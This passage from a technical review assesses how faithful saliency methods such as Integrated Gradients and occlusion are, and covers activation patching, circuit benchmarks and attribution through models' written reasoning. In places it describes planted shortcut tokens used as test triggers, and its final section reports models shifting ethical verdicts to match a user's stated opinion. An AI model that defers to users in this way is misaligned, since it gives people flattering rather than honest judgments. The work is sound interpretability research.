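Their alternative keeps the highest-scoring features and retrains only the model's final layer, using a tenth of the data and training time. They compare the retrained model's accuracy with the accuracy after removing the features with the largest positive or negative scores. The table gives the area between the two accuracy curves, so a larger value is better.

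| Model and images | Plain gradient | IG | IG with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 26.0 | 72.5 | not tested |
| WideResNet, small photographs | −1.4 | 20.0 | not tested |
| EfficientNet, larger photographs | −0.4 | 21.7 | not tested |
| ResNet50, ImageNet photographs | 2.8 | 21.5 | 30.1 |
| Swin transformer, ImageNet photographs | −5.0 | 3.3 | 30.1 |

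IG did well on all four convolutional networks but was close to random on the transformer. Cai and colleagues suggest that the path may cross a long flat region, or that effects may cancel along it. They cancel for $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 1)$, where IG gives both inputs a score of zero. This function is the same as exclusive or on inputs of 0 and 1. Adding noise to the points on the path averages over many slightly different paths, which would explain why the noise helps.

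These results are weaker evidence for IG than they look. For theoretical reasons, Cai and colleagues expected IG to win, and they present its first place on the small datasets as a sign that their test works, so the same result can't also be independent evidence that IG is faithful. The experiments also cover only images, and retraining even one layer tests a slightly different model from the one the scores explain.

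### Planted evidence

Planting a shortcut avoids both retraining and circularity, because researchers know which tokens matter before they compute any scores. In tests by Bastings and colleagues, IG often missed planted tokens in BERT that the L2 norm of the plain gradient almost always found. This also held for a third type of shortcut, in which one token determined the label only if another special token was also present. IG with a mask baseline found 50% to 62% of these tokens across the three datasets, compared with 87% to 99% for the plain gradient.

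On the LSTM, by contrast, when one token determined the label, IG with a zero baseline found it at least 99% of the time on all three datasets. The L2 norm of the gradient found it only 37% of the time in online comments. A method that passes this test on one type of network may therefore fail it on another.

With a zero baseline, IG's precision for BERT was identical to that of the gradient times the input in all nine tests, whether IG used 100 steps or 1,000. Layer normalisation probably explains this. If rescaling the input leaves the output unchanged, then

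$$\nabla F(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \nabla F(x),$$

so the gradient points in the same direction all along the path from zero. Extra steps then make the scores larger without changing their order.

In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) tested both IG and occlusion on generative models. They planted a decisive example instead of a decisive word. In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the prompt. In one of their tasks, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", so the rule could be adding two letters or doubling them. Only one example, where "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two.

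The study used six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, trained them on each task and kept only the correct answers. A saliency method succeeded if it scored the decisive example highest of the ten in the prompt, which would happen 10% of the time by chance. The study also included a recall task, in which the model only had to look up a letter's value in the prompt.

Occluding whole examples generally worked best. IG was the worst of the three gradient methods on all six tasks, and the L1 norm of the plain gradient tended to be the best. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours occlusion, because the model can't identify the rule without the decisive example. The design also put IG at a disadvantage, because IG explained only the probability of the correct answer, while the other methods explained the difference between the correct answer and the one that the wrong rule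 would give. The gradient methods also tended to do worse in larger models, which fits the decline in IG alignment from small to large BERT models.

In Gemma-2-2B, occlusion ranked the decisive example first 92% of the time on the letter-adding task, but only 50% to 56% of the time on the other four tasks with two possible rules. To find out why it did worse on those tasks, the researchers removed the decisive example and recorded which rule the model followed. In one task, the answer was either the letter in a certain position or the letter that differed from the rest. Without the decisive example, the model was right 98% of the time when the position rule was correct and 0.5% of the time when the other rule was correct.

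This model had a default rule that gave the correct answer to half the questions. On those questions, removing the decisive example changed almost nothing, so the example's occlusion score was close to zero. If occlusion succeeded by luck on a tenth of those questions and always succeeded on the rest, its accuracy would be 55%, close to the actual 56%. A default answer can therefore cause occlusion to miss decisive evidence, as suggested above for BERT-small and the word "earlier". This effect doesn't explain every failure. On a task about adjectives and title case, the model's default was much weaker, but occlusion still succeeded only 51% of the time.

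### Is IG faithful for in-context learning?

*Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, a 2025 ICLR workshop paper by Datta, Wang and colleagues, reaches a much more favourable conclusion. They report that IG reliably captures how much each example in a prompt influences the prediction. They also find that later examples generally score higher, as they do with methods that don't use gradients, and that prompt format affects how well IG works.

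The two papers may partly address different questions. An example can influence a prediction by showing the expected format or by resembling the question, even if a different example determines the rule. IG could measure that influence well and still fail to rank the decisive example first. Even so, a reader can't rely on IG with the settings Ye and colleagues used to identify which example revealed the rule.

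The evidence on how position affects attribution is also mixed. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu and colleagues found that IG gave far too much weight to the first few tokens, while Datta and colleagues found higher scores for later examples. Ye and colleagues placed the decisive example at random positions and found that every method's accuracy varied with its position. On the recall task, IG did better when the example came near the end. Sun cautions that preferences for certain positions may come from the model, the explanation method or both.

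### A deletion test on questions about a passage

Huang and Chan's comparison includes BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, along with two sets of film reviews. Huang and Chan removed 5% of the tokens at a time and measured how often the answer changed. The table gives the area under the curve of answer changes against tokens removed, so higher is better.

| Model and task | IG | Value zeroing | Random |
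|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, full film reviews | 0.169 | 0.262 | 0.177 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, film-review sentences | 0.282 | 0.346 | 0.287 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, yes-or-no questions | 0.285 | 0.249 | 0.229 |
| Mistral 7B, full film reviews | 0.173 | 0.242 | 0.189 |
| Mistral 7B, film-review sentences | 0.301 | 0.349 | 0.290 |
| Mistral 7B, yes-or-no questions | 0.281 | 0.258 | 0.234 |

Averaged over the tasks, IG was only slightly better than random and clearly worse than value zeroing. On questions about a passage, however, IG beat value zeroing in both models, even though the test should favour value zeroing. The gap was larger in a second test, which started with an empty input and restored the highest-scoring tokens first. For yes-or-no questions in that test, IG scored 0.114 with Llama and 0.131 with Mistral, against 0.190 and 0.197 for value zeroing (lower is better).

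The plain gradient did slightly better than IG on these questions, so the advantage isn't specific to IG. But it shows that a ranking of methods from sentiment classification may not hold for question answering, and most published deletion tests use sentiment classification.

Huang and Chan also found a flaw in a softer deletion test, which Zhao and Shan used to argue that their substitution method, ReAGent, is more faithful than IG. This test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, so a method that gives higher scores overall keeps more of the text. On full film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average, compared with 18 for IG, and then beat IG on sufficiency, 0.132 to 0.089.

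When Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same amount of text, IG did better than random on the same reviews, 0.585 to 0.551. It also beat ReAGent on three of four averages across tasks and nearly matched it on the fourth. But they ran ReAGent with few rounds of replacement to save time, which may have weakened it.

### What a good deletion score supports

A good deletion score is evidence for only the most modest of the three claims that a saliency score might support, that the tokens influenced this output. It applies to the top tokens as a group, relative to whatever replaced them, and doesn't confirm each token's individual score. The evidence is much stronger if deleting these tokens also affects the output more than deleting random ones.

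A deletion test is weak evidence of how a model responds to realistic edits. Deleting "2003" from the film passage leaves one date and an incomplete sentence, while changing it to "1925" leaves a fluent passage with a different correct answer. A model could respond strongly to the deletion and still ignore the changed date.

Deletion scores, like occlusion scores, depend only on the model's outputs, so they also can't show that a model compared the dates. Tests with planted shortcuts have a similar limit. When the label depended on which of two tokens came first, Bastings and colleagues gave a method a perfect score if it ranked both tokens at the top. Such a method has found the right tokens, but its scores don't show that their order matters.

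## From influential words to the model's internal steps

Two networks can give the same output for every input but compute it in different steps. IG and occlusion must then give both networks the same scores, so the scores can't show which steps either network took. This is the main argument against reading a heat map as a record of reasoning, and it applies even when both calculations are exact.

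### Comparing the dates or looking up the answer

Suppose films can date only from 1925, 1932, 1968 or 2003. Four numbers $x_i$ represent the date of *Blind Shaft*, with a 1 for the right year and a 0 for the others, and four numbers $z_j$ do the same for *The Mask of Fu Manchu*. The target score is 1 if *The Mask of Fu Manchu* is older, −1 if *Blind Shaft* is older and 0 if they date from the same year.

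One network stores an answer $T_{ij}$ for each of the 16 pairs of years and looks up the right one:

$$F = \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, x_i z_j.$$

The other network compares the dates. For each year $k$, it works out whether *Blind Shaft* came out later than $k$, by adding up the entries for later years, and does the same for the other film:

$$X_k = \sum_{i > k} x_i, \qquad Z_k = \sum_{j > k} z_j, \qquad F = \sum_k X_k z_k - \sum_k Z_k x_k.$$

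Multiplying out the second formula gives the first, so the networks give the same output for every input, including blends of years. For the dates 2003 and 1932, with a baseline of zeros, IG gives each date a score of ½ and occlusion gives each a score of 1 in both networks.

The difference appears only inside the networks. The network that compares dates has a single internal number that indicates whether *Blind Shaft* is later than 1932. The network uses this number whether the film dates from 1968 or 2003, so setting it to 0 disrupts both comparisons. In the lookup network, erasing the stored answer for 2003 and 1932 doesn't affect the answer for 1968 and 1932.

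Sundararajan and colleagues chose this invariance because training could settle on either of two sets of parameters that compute the same function, and they did not want the scores to depend on which one it finds. That is a good reason if the scores are meant to divide credit among the inputs. But the invariance also means that IG cannot describe the steps between input and output, and their paper says that they had not addressed "the logic employed by the network".

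A real model is unlikely to store every answer. A table for all ordered pairs of years from 1900 to 2026 would need 16,129 entries and would have no entry for a film from 1899. Correct answers for many unusual pairs make a lookup table an implausible explanation. But that evidence comes from the model's answers to many questions, not from the scores for a single question. It also can't distinguish between procedures that always give the same answer, such as subtracting the years and comparing them digit by digit.

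### Networks that agree only on real text

Two trained models could produce the same outputs on all real text but respond differently to the blended embeddings on IG's path. Their IG scores can then differ, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the models use different internal steps.

For example, let $a$ and $b$ equal 1 when a token is present and 0 when a mask replaces it. The functions $ab$ and $a^2b$ have the same value for all four texts the model could receive, so occlusion gives both tokens a score of 1 in either case. But IG gives the tokens ½ and ½ for $ab$, and ⅔ and ⅓ for $a^2b$.

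A more extreme case is $6a(1-a)b$, which is 0 for all four texts. Along IG's path, where both variables equal $\alpha$, the scores are

$$\text{IG}_a = \int_0^1 6(1-2\alpha)\alpha\, d\alpha = -1, \qquad \text{IG}_b = \int_0^1 6\alpha(1-\alpha)\, d\alpha = 1.$$

The two scores add up to 0, as completeness requires, so they would pass the usual check. Yet both are large, even though neither token ever changes the output. A trained transformer is unlikely to contain exactly this function, but ordinary training doesn't rule out something similar, because it never tests the model on blends.

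### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues (*PNAS*, January 2024) studied a different inference, from a feature's score to how the output would respond if that feature changed. They proved that for any method that satisfies completeness and linearity, such as IG, no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better predictions than random guessing across a broad enough set of models.

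Because IG is linear, the earlier example of two functions with the same score extends to any model. If a feature $x$ has a baseline of 0 and an input value of 1, adding $c\,x(x-1)$ to the target score leaves every IG score unchanged, because this function is 0 at both the baseline and the input. But it changes the slope at the input by $c$, which can be any number.

The theorem doesn't cover occlusion, but occlusion has a simpler version of the same problem with text. Its score for "2003" depends on the model's outputs with "2003" and with the replacement, and these don't determine the model's output with "1925". IG doesn't evaluate the model with "1925" either, unless the embedding of "1925" lies on IG's path.

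IG satisfies both of the properties in the theorem, so Sarpong and Commey overstate the result when they summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable. The theorem is also not directly about internal steps, but a score that can't guarantee a correct prediction of the output is a weak basis for claims about how the model computed it.

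### Which inferences from a score are valid

Scores for inputs can still lead researchers to facts about a network's internal structure. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that predicts whether a molecule will be active against a biological target. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. This made the researchers suspect a problem with the network, and when they inspected its architecture, they found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about their bonds. As a result, all atoms of the same type with the same numbers of each kind of bond contributed identically.

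The table sets out the inferences that a reader of a heat map might make about a language model.

| Inference | From occlusion | From IG |
|---|---|---|
| A high score means that the token affected this output | Valid for the replacement used | Can fail because of blended inputs |
| A high score means that the model used the token in the expected step | Fails if the token feeds a shortcut | Fails for the same reason |
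| A low score means that the model did not use the token | Fails through redundancy or cancellation | Fails through cancellation |
| A high score for a shortcut word means that the model skipped the expected step | Fails if both processes run | Fails for the same reason |

Redundancy mainly affects occlusion, which can give zero to both mentions of a repeated date, while IG divides the credit between them.

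Cancellation affects both methods differently. In IG, positive and negative gradients can cancel along the path, as they do for exclusive or. Occlusion misses a token's effects when they cancel in the output. Suppose "1932" raises the answer's logit by 2 through a comparison of dates and lowers it by 2 because the model associates that year with another film. Removing the token removes both effects, so its occlusion score is zero.

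A low score can still count against a proposed step if the proposal is specific enough. If a model chooses the film only by comparing the two dates in the passage, exchanging those dates must reverse its answer. Low occlusion scores for both years would be a good reason to try this edit. If the answer stays the same, the comparison did not determine it, though the model might still have compared the dates.

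### The same two operations inside the network

To test for a step directly, researchers change the model's internal numbers. The usual method is activation patching, which applies the idea behind occlusion to a component such as an attention head. It needs two prompts, for example the film passage with *Blind Shaft* dated 2003 and the same passage with the date changed to 1925. Let $a$ be the component's output, called its activation, on the original prompt, and $a + \delta$ its activation on the other one. The program runs the original prompt, overwrites $a$ with $a + \delta$, lets the later layers recompute and records the change in the target score $M$:

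$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a).$$

The replacement comes from a real prompt instead of a mask or a list of zeros. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that study models' internal mechanisms, gives the usual reason, which is that each component then takes only values it would have on some actual input. The combination of values can still be unusual, because one of them comes from a different prompt.

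Activation patching takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, using the gradient at the original activation:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta.$$

This is the internal counterpart of multiplying a token's gradient by the change in its embedding, and it has the same weakness. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains, the estimate is small wherever the gradient is close to zero, however much the activation matters. The remedy is also the same, which is to average the gradient along a path:

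$$\Delta_{\text{IG}} = \delta \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla M(a + t\delta)\, dt.$$

If only one component moves along the path, completeness makes this integral exactly equal to $\Delta$, so IG gives the same result as activation patching but takes longer. IG saves time only when many components move at once, and it then divides the effects of their interactions among them, as it does with tokens.

Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post on using IG between hidden layers, compares the number of passes needed to measure every connection between two neighbouring layers with $d$ features each. Removal takes about $d^2$ forward passes, while IG takes about $d$ backward passes for each step along the path. The researchers say they have no principled way to choose a baseline. One commenter doubts that completeness is worth having. Replying to another commenter, one of the researchers explains that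 they wanted to measure only how strong an interaction is: "Not a description of what the interaction is doing computationally."

Activation patching has the same limit. It intervenes on a component inside the network instead of on the input, so it treats less of the network as a black box, but that black box still includes the layers between the component and the output. A large effect shows that the component's activation matters, but it does not show how the rest of the network uses that activation.

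### How well gradients predict internal interventions

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching on 14 combinations of model and task. The three tasks were completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name, completing a range of years with a later year, and recalling facts.

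They measured the average error of the estimates for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The table covers the nine combinations for which they also ran IG, using ten steps and one component at a time.

| Task | Model | Attribution patching | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 | 18.1% | 3.3% |
| Names | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| Names | Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 6.6% |
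| Names | Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 17.3% |
| Years | GPT-2 | 44.1% | 33.0% |
| Years | Pythia-410M | 35.7% | 24.6% |
| Facts | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6% | 32.0% |
| Facts | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 40.6% |
| Facts | Pythia-410M | 68.7% | 63.9% |

IG reduced the error every time, but in most models the reduction was much smaller for years and facts than for names. IG's estimates were still off by a quarter to a third of the range on the year task, which is the closest to a comparison of dates.

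The remaining errors on facts are puzzling because IG's error should fall to zero with enough steps when only one component changes at a time. Ten steps may be too few, but Zhang and Wang's own correction, which also uses the curvature of the target score at five points on the path, had an error within about half a percentage point of IG's on all three models. Since two different approximations leave nearly the same error, the gradient and the intervention may be measuring slightly different things.

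Zhang and Wang traced most of attribution patching's error to how later parts of the network respond when a component is changed, rather than to the component itself. Curvature across the whole network was 2 to 66 times the component's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so a correction at the component alone can't fix the estimate.

Poor estimates of effect sizes can still give a useful ranking. On the name task in GPT-2, attribution patching identified 19 of the 20 most important heads. It ranked the other, which detects repeated words, 27th although its true effect placed it 7th, so a researcher who examined only the top 20 would have missed it.

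Agreement also varies greatly between components and models. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of only 0.006 on the name task for the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Large. Their own method, which replaces gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, raised the correlation to 0.956. Relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network by a different rule for each kind of layer. Sundararajan and colleagues had criticised it because it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. But some dependence on how the network is built is unavoidable when locating internal components, since activation patching has it too.

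*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) made the same comparison for two models that control robots. The correlation between attribution and activation patching was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5. A high correlation in one model therefore doesn't guarantee a high correlation in another, even when both do a similar job.

A few exact measurements can show how far to trust the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, the estimates for many components err in the same direction. They measured a small sample exactly, shifted the other estimates by the sample's median error and used the remaining measurements to check the largest estimates. With 256 measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same amount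 of time to check only the largest estimates.

Corrections learned from other prompts were less reliable. They cut the error in components' average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall but raised it by 52% on the name task for Qwen2.5-7B.

### When other components compensate

Even an exact intervention can understate what a component normally does, because other components may respond to its removal. Suppose that a component with activation $p$ supplies the answer, and a backup becomes active only when $p$ falls below 0.8:

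$$M = p + \text{ReLU}(0.8 - p).$$

Normally $p = 1$, the backup contributes nothing, and the target score is 1. Setting $p$ to 0 activates the backup, so the score falls only to 0.8. Activation patching therefore gives the component an effect of 0.2, although it supplied the whole score in the normal run. IG along the same path also gives 0.2.

The gradient at the normal activation is 1, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 1.0. This is five times the actual effect of removing the component, but it exactly matches what the component contributed before anything else changed. A researcher can measure that contribution by removing the component while holding the backup at its normal value of 0, which lowers the score from 1 to 0.

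Kevin Wang and colleagues found backups of this kind in GPT-2 small, in the study that introduced the name task. When they disabled the attention heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads took over some of the copying. A small effect in activation patching is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant, just as a low occlusion score is weak evidence that a token is unimportant.

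Interactions between components also help explain a surprising result in the MIB benchmark. The benchmark ranks the connections between components by their estimated effects and keeps only the highest-ranked ones. It then measures how closely this reduced network, called a circuit, matches the full model's behaviour. The table gives the average distance from the full model's behaviour over many circuit sizes, so lower is better.

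| Task and model | Random | Activation patching | Attribution patching | IG along the path between inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Simple multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | not tested | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Exact measurements did much worse than estimates on the Qwen model. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples, because exact patching is slow. They also point out that measuring each removal separately may not predict the effect of many removals together. IG gave the best results on average, but it did slightly worse than attribution patching on both question sets in the table, so its advantage on the name task doesn't carry over to every kind of question answering.

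### A fact that appears nowhere in the prompt

An intermediate step can involve a fact that the prompt never states. A model could complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" by first working out that the state is Texas. IG and occlusion score only the tokens in the prompt, so they can score "Dallas", "state" and "capital" but not "Texas". High scores for "Dallas" and "capital" would also fit a model that had memorised a direct association between those words and "Austin".

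In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the missing step in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable replacement for the model's feed-forward blocks, with 30 million features, which are internal signals that often correspond to recognisable concepts. For this prompt, they traced a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

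A path through the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it in the original. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features instead weakened the features for naming a capital and left the Texas features almost unchanged. The researchers then ran a similar prompt about Oakland to identify features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

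This result is much stronger evidence of a step than any token score. The prompt still contained "Dallas", and the answer changed to the one expected from a two-step process. If the model had only a direct association between Dallas and Austin, changing its representation of the state would not have produced California's capital.

Lindsey and colleagues found that a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operated alongside this step, so the experiment doesn't show that the model relied on the step alone. To suppress features, they set them to negative multiples of their normal values, a stronger change than removing them. The changed answer therefore shows that the Texas features can control the answer, but not how much the answer normally depends on them.

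The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The replacement also takes the model's attention patterns as given. In the film question, attention probably plays a large part in connecting each title to its date, so this method would leave an important part of the reasoning unexplained.

### Testing whether a step gives the predicted answer

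The Texas experiment is convincing because the researchers predicted the model's specific new answer, not just that its answer would change. Mueller and colleagues turned such predictions into a score. A researcher proposes an intermediate step, finds where the model might represent the step's result, and replaces that representation with the one from another prompt. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model then gives exactly the answer the proposed step implies.

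For example, adding 17 and 25 involves carrying a 1 from the units to the tens, but adding 30 and 47 does not. If a model represents the carry separately, copying that representation from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. Neither sum equals 32, so copying the second sum's answer, 77, can't produce this result.

They also tested whether models answer multiple-choice questions by first finding the position of the right choice and then retrieving its letter. The copied representation came from a question that had its answer in a different position, different letters for its choices, or both. When both differ, the model should give the original question's letter at the new position if the representation contains the position, and the other question's letter if it contains the answer's letter.

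The table shows the results for distributed alignment search, a method that learns which part of a layer's activations to copy.

| Proposed intermediate result | Model | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, easier science questions | Gemma-2 2B | 76% | 88% |
| Position of the answer, easier science questions | Llama-3.1 8B | 74% | 84% |
| Carried 1 in two-digit addition | Gemma-2 2B | 31% | 35% |
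| Carried 1 in two-digit addition | Llama-3.1 8B | 54% | 65% |

The evidence for a separate position is strong in both models, but the evidence for a separate carry is much weaker. A low score doesn't prove that a step is absent, because the search may have missed its representation. The search trains on examples of the desired outcome, so a high score shows that part of the activations can play the proposed role, but not how the model computed the value found there.

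For the film question, a researcher could copy the internal representation of *Blind Shaft*'s date from a passage that says 1925, and then from one that says 1968. A model that compares dates should switch its answer to *Blind Shaft* for 1925 but not for 1968. That result would be evidence that the model doesn't treat every year beginning with "19" as equally old, but it wouldn't rule out the lookup network, which would give the same answers. To rule out the lookup network, the researcher would need to find an internal number that several pairs of years share, such as the one for "later than 1932", and show that changing it affects all of those pairs.

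## Saliency scores for models that write out their reasoning

Many current models write a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before they answer. For the film question, it might read, "Blind Shaft came out in 2003. The Mask of Fu Manchu came out in 1932. 1932 is earlier than 2003." The model then generates its answer from both the passage and the chain, so it can use the dates in the passage directly, or copy them into the chain and use the copies. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that reason over images and text.

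### Scores that stop at the last written step

Suppose the model names the right film with a probability of 0.95. Masking "1932" only in the passage lowers the probability to 0.94, so the year's occlusion score there is 0.01. Masking it only in the chain of thought lowers the probability to 0.60, which gives a score of 0.35. A heat map for the answer would shade the chain of thought and leave the passage almost blank.

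But the model wrote "1932" because the passage contained it. If the program masks the year in the passage and lets the model write a new chain, the probability might fall to 0.55, which gives a score of 0.40. Both scores for the passage are correct. The first measures the year's direct effect on the answer while the written chain stays fixed, and the second also includes its effect through the chain.

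IG also keeps the written text fixed when it scores the answer. Choosing a token is an all-or-nothing step, so no gradient passes through the choice of "1932" over another year. The passage can still have some influence on the answer through the chain, because the numbers the model computes at the written "1932" depend partly on the passage and can change even when the token doesn't.

An early study by Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023), *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, may have run into this problem. They used the gradient times the input and the L1 norm of the gradient, but not IG. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, eight example questions with either short explanations or bare answers. They then asked it 50 questions from each of four datasets and scored the words that a person would consider relevant. With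 explanations, these words' scores for the final answer fell on every dataset with every method, although the researchers had expected them to rise.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the scores were spread over more tokens. The model may also have relied on its own written steps instead of the question. The comparison covers only words in the question, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

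The scores also varied less with chains of thought, both when the researchers reworded questions and when they generated 20 answers to the same question. The model may have used the question more consistently, but smaller scores also tend to vary less. Chains of thought improved accuracy only on film-review sentiment, from 50% to 64%, so these results may not apply to models that reason well.

### Chaining scores back to the prompt

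CAGE, the method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, follows influence back through the chain. It works with any saliency method, including IG and occlusion:

1. For each generated token, the program scores every earlier token, whether it comes from the prompt or from the model's own text.
2. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total, so that the scores for each generated token add up to 1.
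3. It multiplies the scores along every path from the answer back to the prompt and adds up the results for each prompt token.

If $A$ is the table of scores after the second step, the third step computes

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term contains direct influence, the second contains influence through one written token, and so on.

Suppose the chain for the film question has two sentences, the first giving the date of *Blind Shaft* and the second the date of *The Mask of Fu Manchu*. The answer gets 0.5 of its score from the second sentence, 0.3 from the first, and 0.1 each from the question and the passage's sentence about *The Mask of Fu Manchu*. The first sentence gets 0.8 of its score from the passage's sentence about *Blind Shaft* and 0.2 from the question. The second gets 0.8 from the passage's sentence about *The Mask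 of Fu Manchu*, 0.1 from the question and 0.1 from the first sentence.

| Part of the prompt | Direct score for the answer | Score after chaining |
|---|---|---|
| Passage: date of *The Mask of Fu Manchu* | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Passage: date of *Blind Shaft* | 0 | 0.28 |
| Question | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The direct scores miss the date of *Blind Shaft* altogether. Chaining gives the date a total score of 0.28, the sum of 0.3 × 0.8 through the sentence the model wrote about it and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 through both written sentences.

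The chained scores always add up to 1, even if the model learned both dates in training and hardly used the passage, so they can show how influence divides among parts of the prompt but not whether the prompt mattered much. Multiplying scores can also credit a part of the prompt that didn't affect the answer. For example, a sentence the model writes may take the film's name from the question and the year from the passage. If the answer depends only on the year, a score for the whole sentence will still give the question some of the credit.

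The researchers describe CAGE as an abstraction rather than a direct account of the model's internal computation. They discard negative scores because chaining them can flip the sign repeatedly and cancel real influence.

### What chaining improves

The CAGE paper compared chained scores with direct ones using five saliency methods, two versions of Llama 3 and two of Qwen 3. In deletion tests on prompt sentences, covering fact retrieval and multi-step questions about passages, chained scores did better in all 40 comparisons for the larger model in each family, by 11% on average. They also did better in all 40 comparisons for the smaller models, again by 11% on average, and in all 40 on arithmetic problems, by 16%.

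Winning 120 of 120 comparisons is strong evidence that direct scores omit influential parts of the prompt. But the tests measure the probability of text the model has already written, so they don't show what it would write without the deleted sentences.

The paper's headline gain of up to 40% comes from another test, which uses arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added. It measures the percentage of relevant sentences whose scores are between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the total. Chaining scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons. In the paper's example, every second sentence is irrelevant, so giving all the sentences the same score would produce a perfect result. Part of the gain may therefore come from spreading scores more evenly.

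IG and occlusion also rank differently on the two tests. The table gives the results for chained scores on the arithmetic problems. Higher is better for coverage, and lower is better for deletion.

| Model | Coverage, IG | Coverage, occlusion | Deletion, IG | Deletion, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.635 | 0.420 | 0.229 | 0.213 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.151 | 0.437 | 0.412 | 0.221 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.414 | 0.442 | 0.297 | 0.184 |
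| Qwen 3 8B | 0.580 | 0.425 | 0.196 | 0.154 |

Occlusion did better in every deletion test, but both occlusion and the tests replace sentences with the same end-of-text token, which gives occlusion an advantage.

### Explaining the whole response at once

Another approach is to explain the probability of the entire response instead of the answer alone. If "1932" is missing from the passage, the model becomes much less likely to write it in its reasoning, so the year gets a high score without chaining. But the scores no longer isolate the choice of film, because a word in the prompt that affects only the style of the reasoning also gets credit.

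*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this target. It runs the model with the real context and again with the context masked, keeping the response fixed, then passes the difference back through the network. Ordinary gradients use the slope of each operation at the real input, but DeltaTrace uses the slope of the line between the operation's values in the two runs. For the flat function used earlier to introduce IG, the output rises by 1 as the input rises by 2, so this slope is ½ and the input's score is 2 × ½ = 1, the same as with IG. The scores satisfy completeness, and the method never runs the model on blended inputs.

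In one test, the model had to follow a series of variable assignments to find a value. Liang and colleagues selected the highest-scoring 10% to 30% of tokens and checked how many of the relevant assignments they included. On average, the tokens selected using DeltaTrace included 88% of them, compared with 30% for a perturbation method that works like occlusion and about 18% expected from random selection. The scores were for the answer only, so the model's written reasoning may have hidden the effect of removing assignments from the prompt. The study did not test this possibility or include IG in its comparisons.

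### IG and ablation inside reasoning models

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (October 2026) makes the most direct recent comparison of IG with removing one thing at a time. The study examines how a user's suggestion affects answers about ethical disputes. It scores learned edits to the activations of Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, not words in the prompt.

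The suggestion "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think" lowered the models' accuracy, measured against an online community's verdicts, from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma and from 72.3% to 62.5% for DeepSeek.

IG scored each edit by how much it helped close the gap in next-token probabilities between the prompts with and without the suggestion, using 16 steps from no edits to all of them. Occlusion removed one edit at a time and measured the effect on the same gap. Both methods treated a missing edit as zero, which avoids the mismatched settings in many comparisons of the two.

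The table compares the median rank correlations for IG and edit size with those for RelP, the relevance-propagation method that agreed well with activation patching in GPT-2. Each correlation covers ten edits per response, the five with the largest scores and five random ones.

| Basis for the ranking | Gemma | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the edit | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| RelP | 0.18 | 0.16 |

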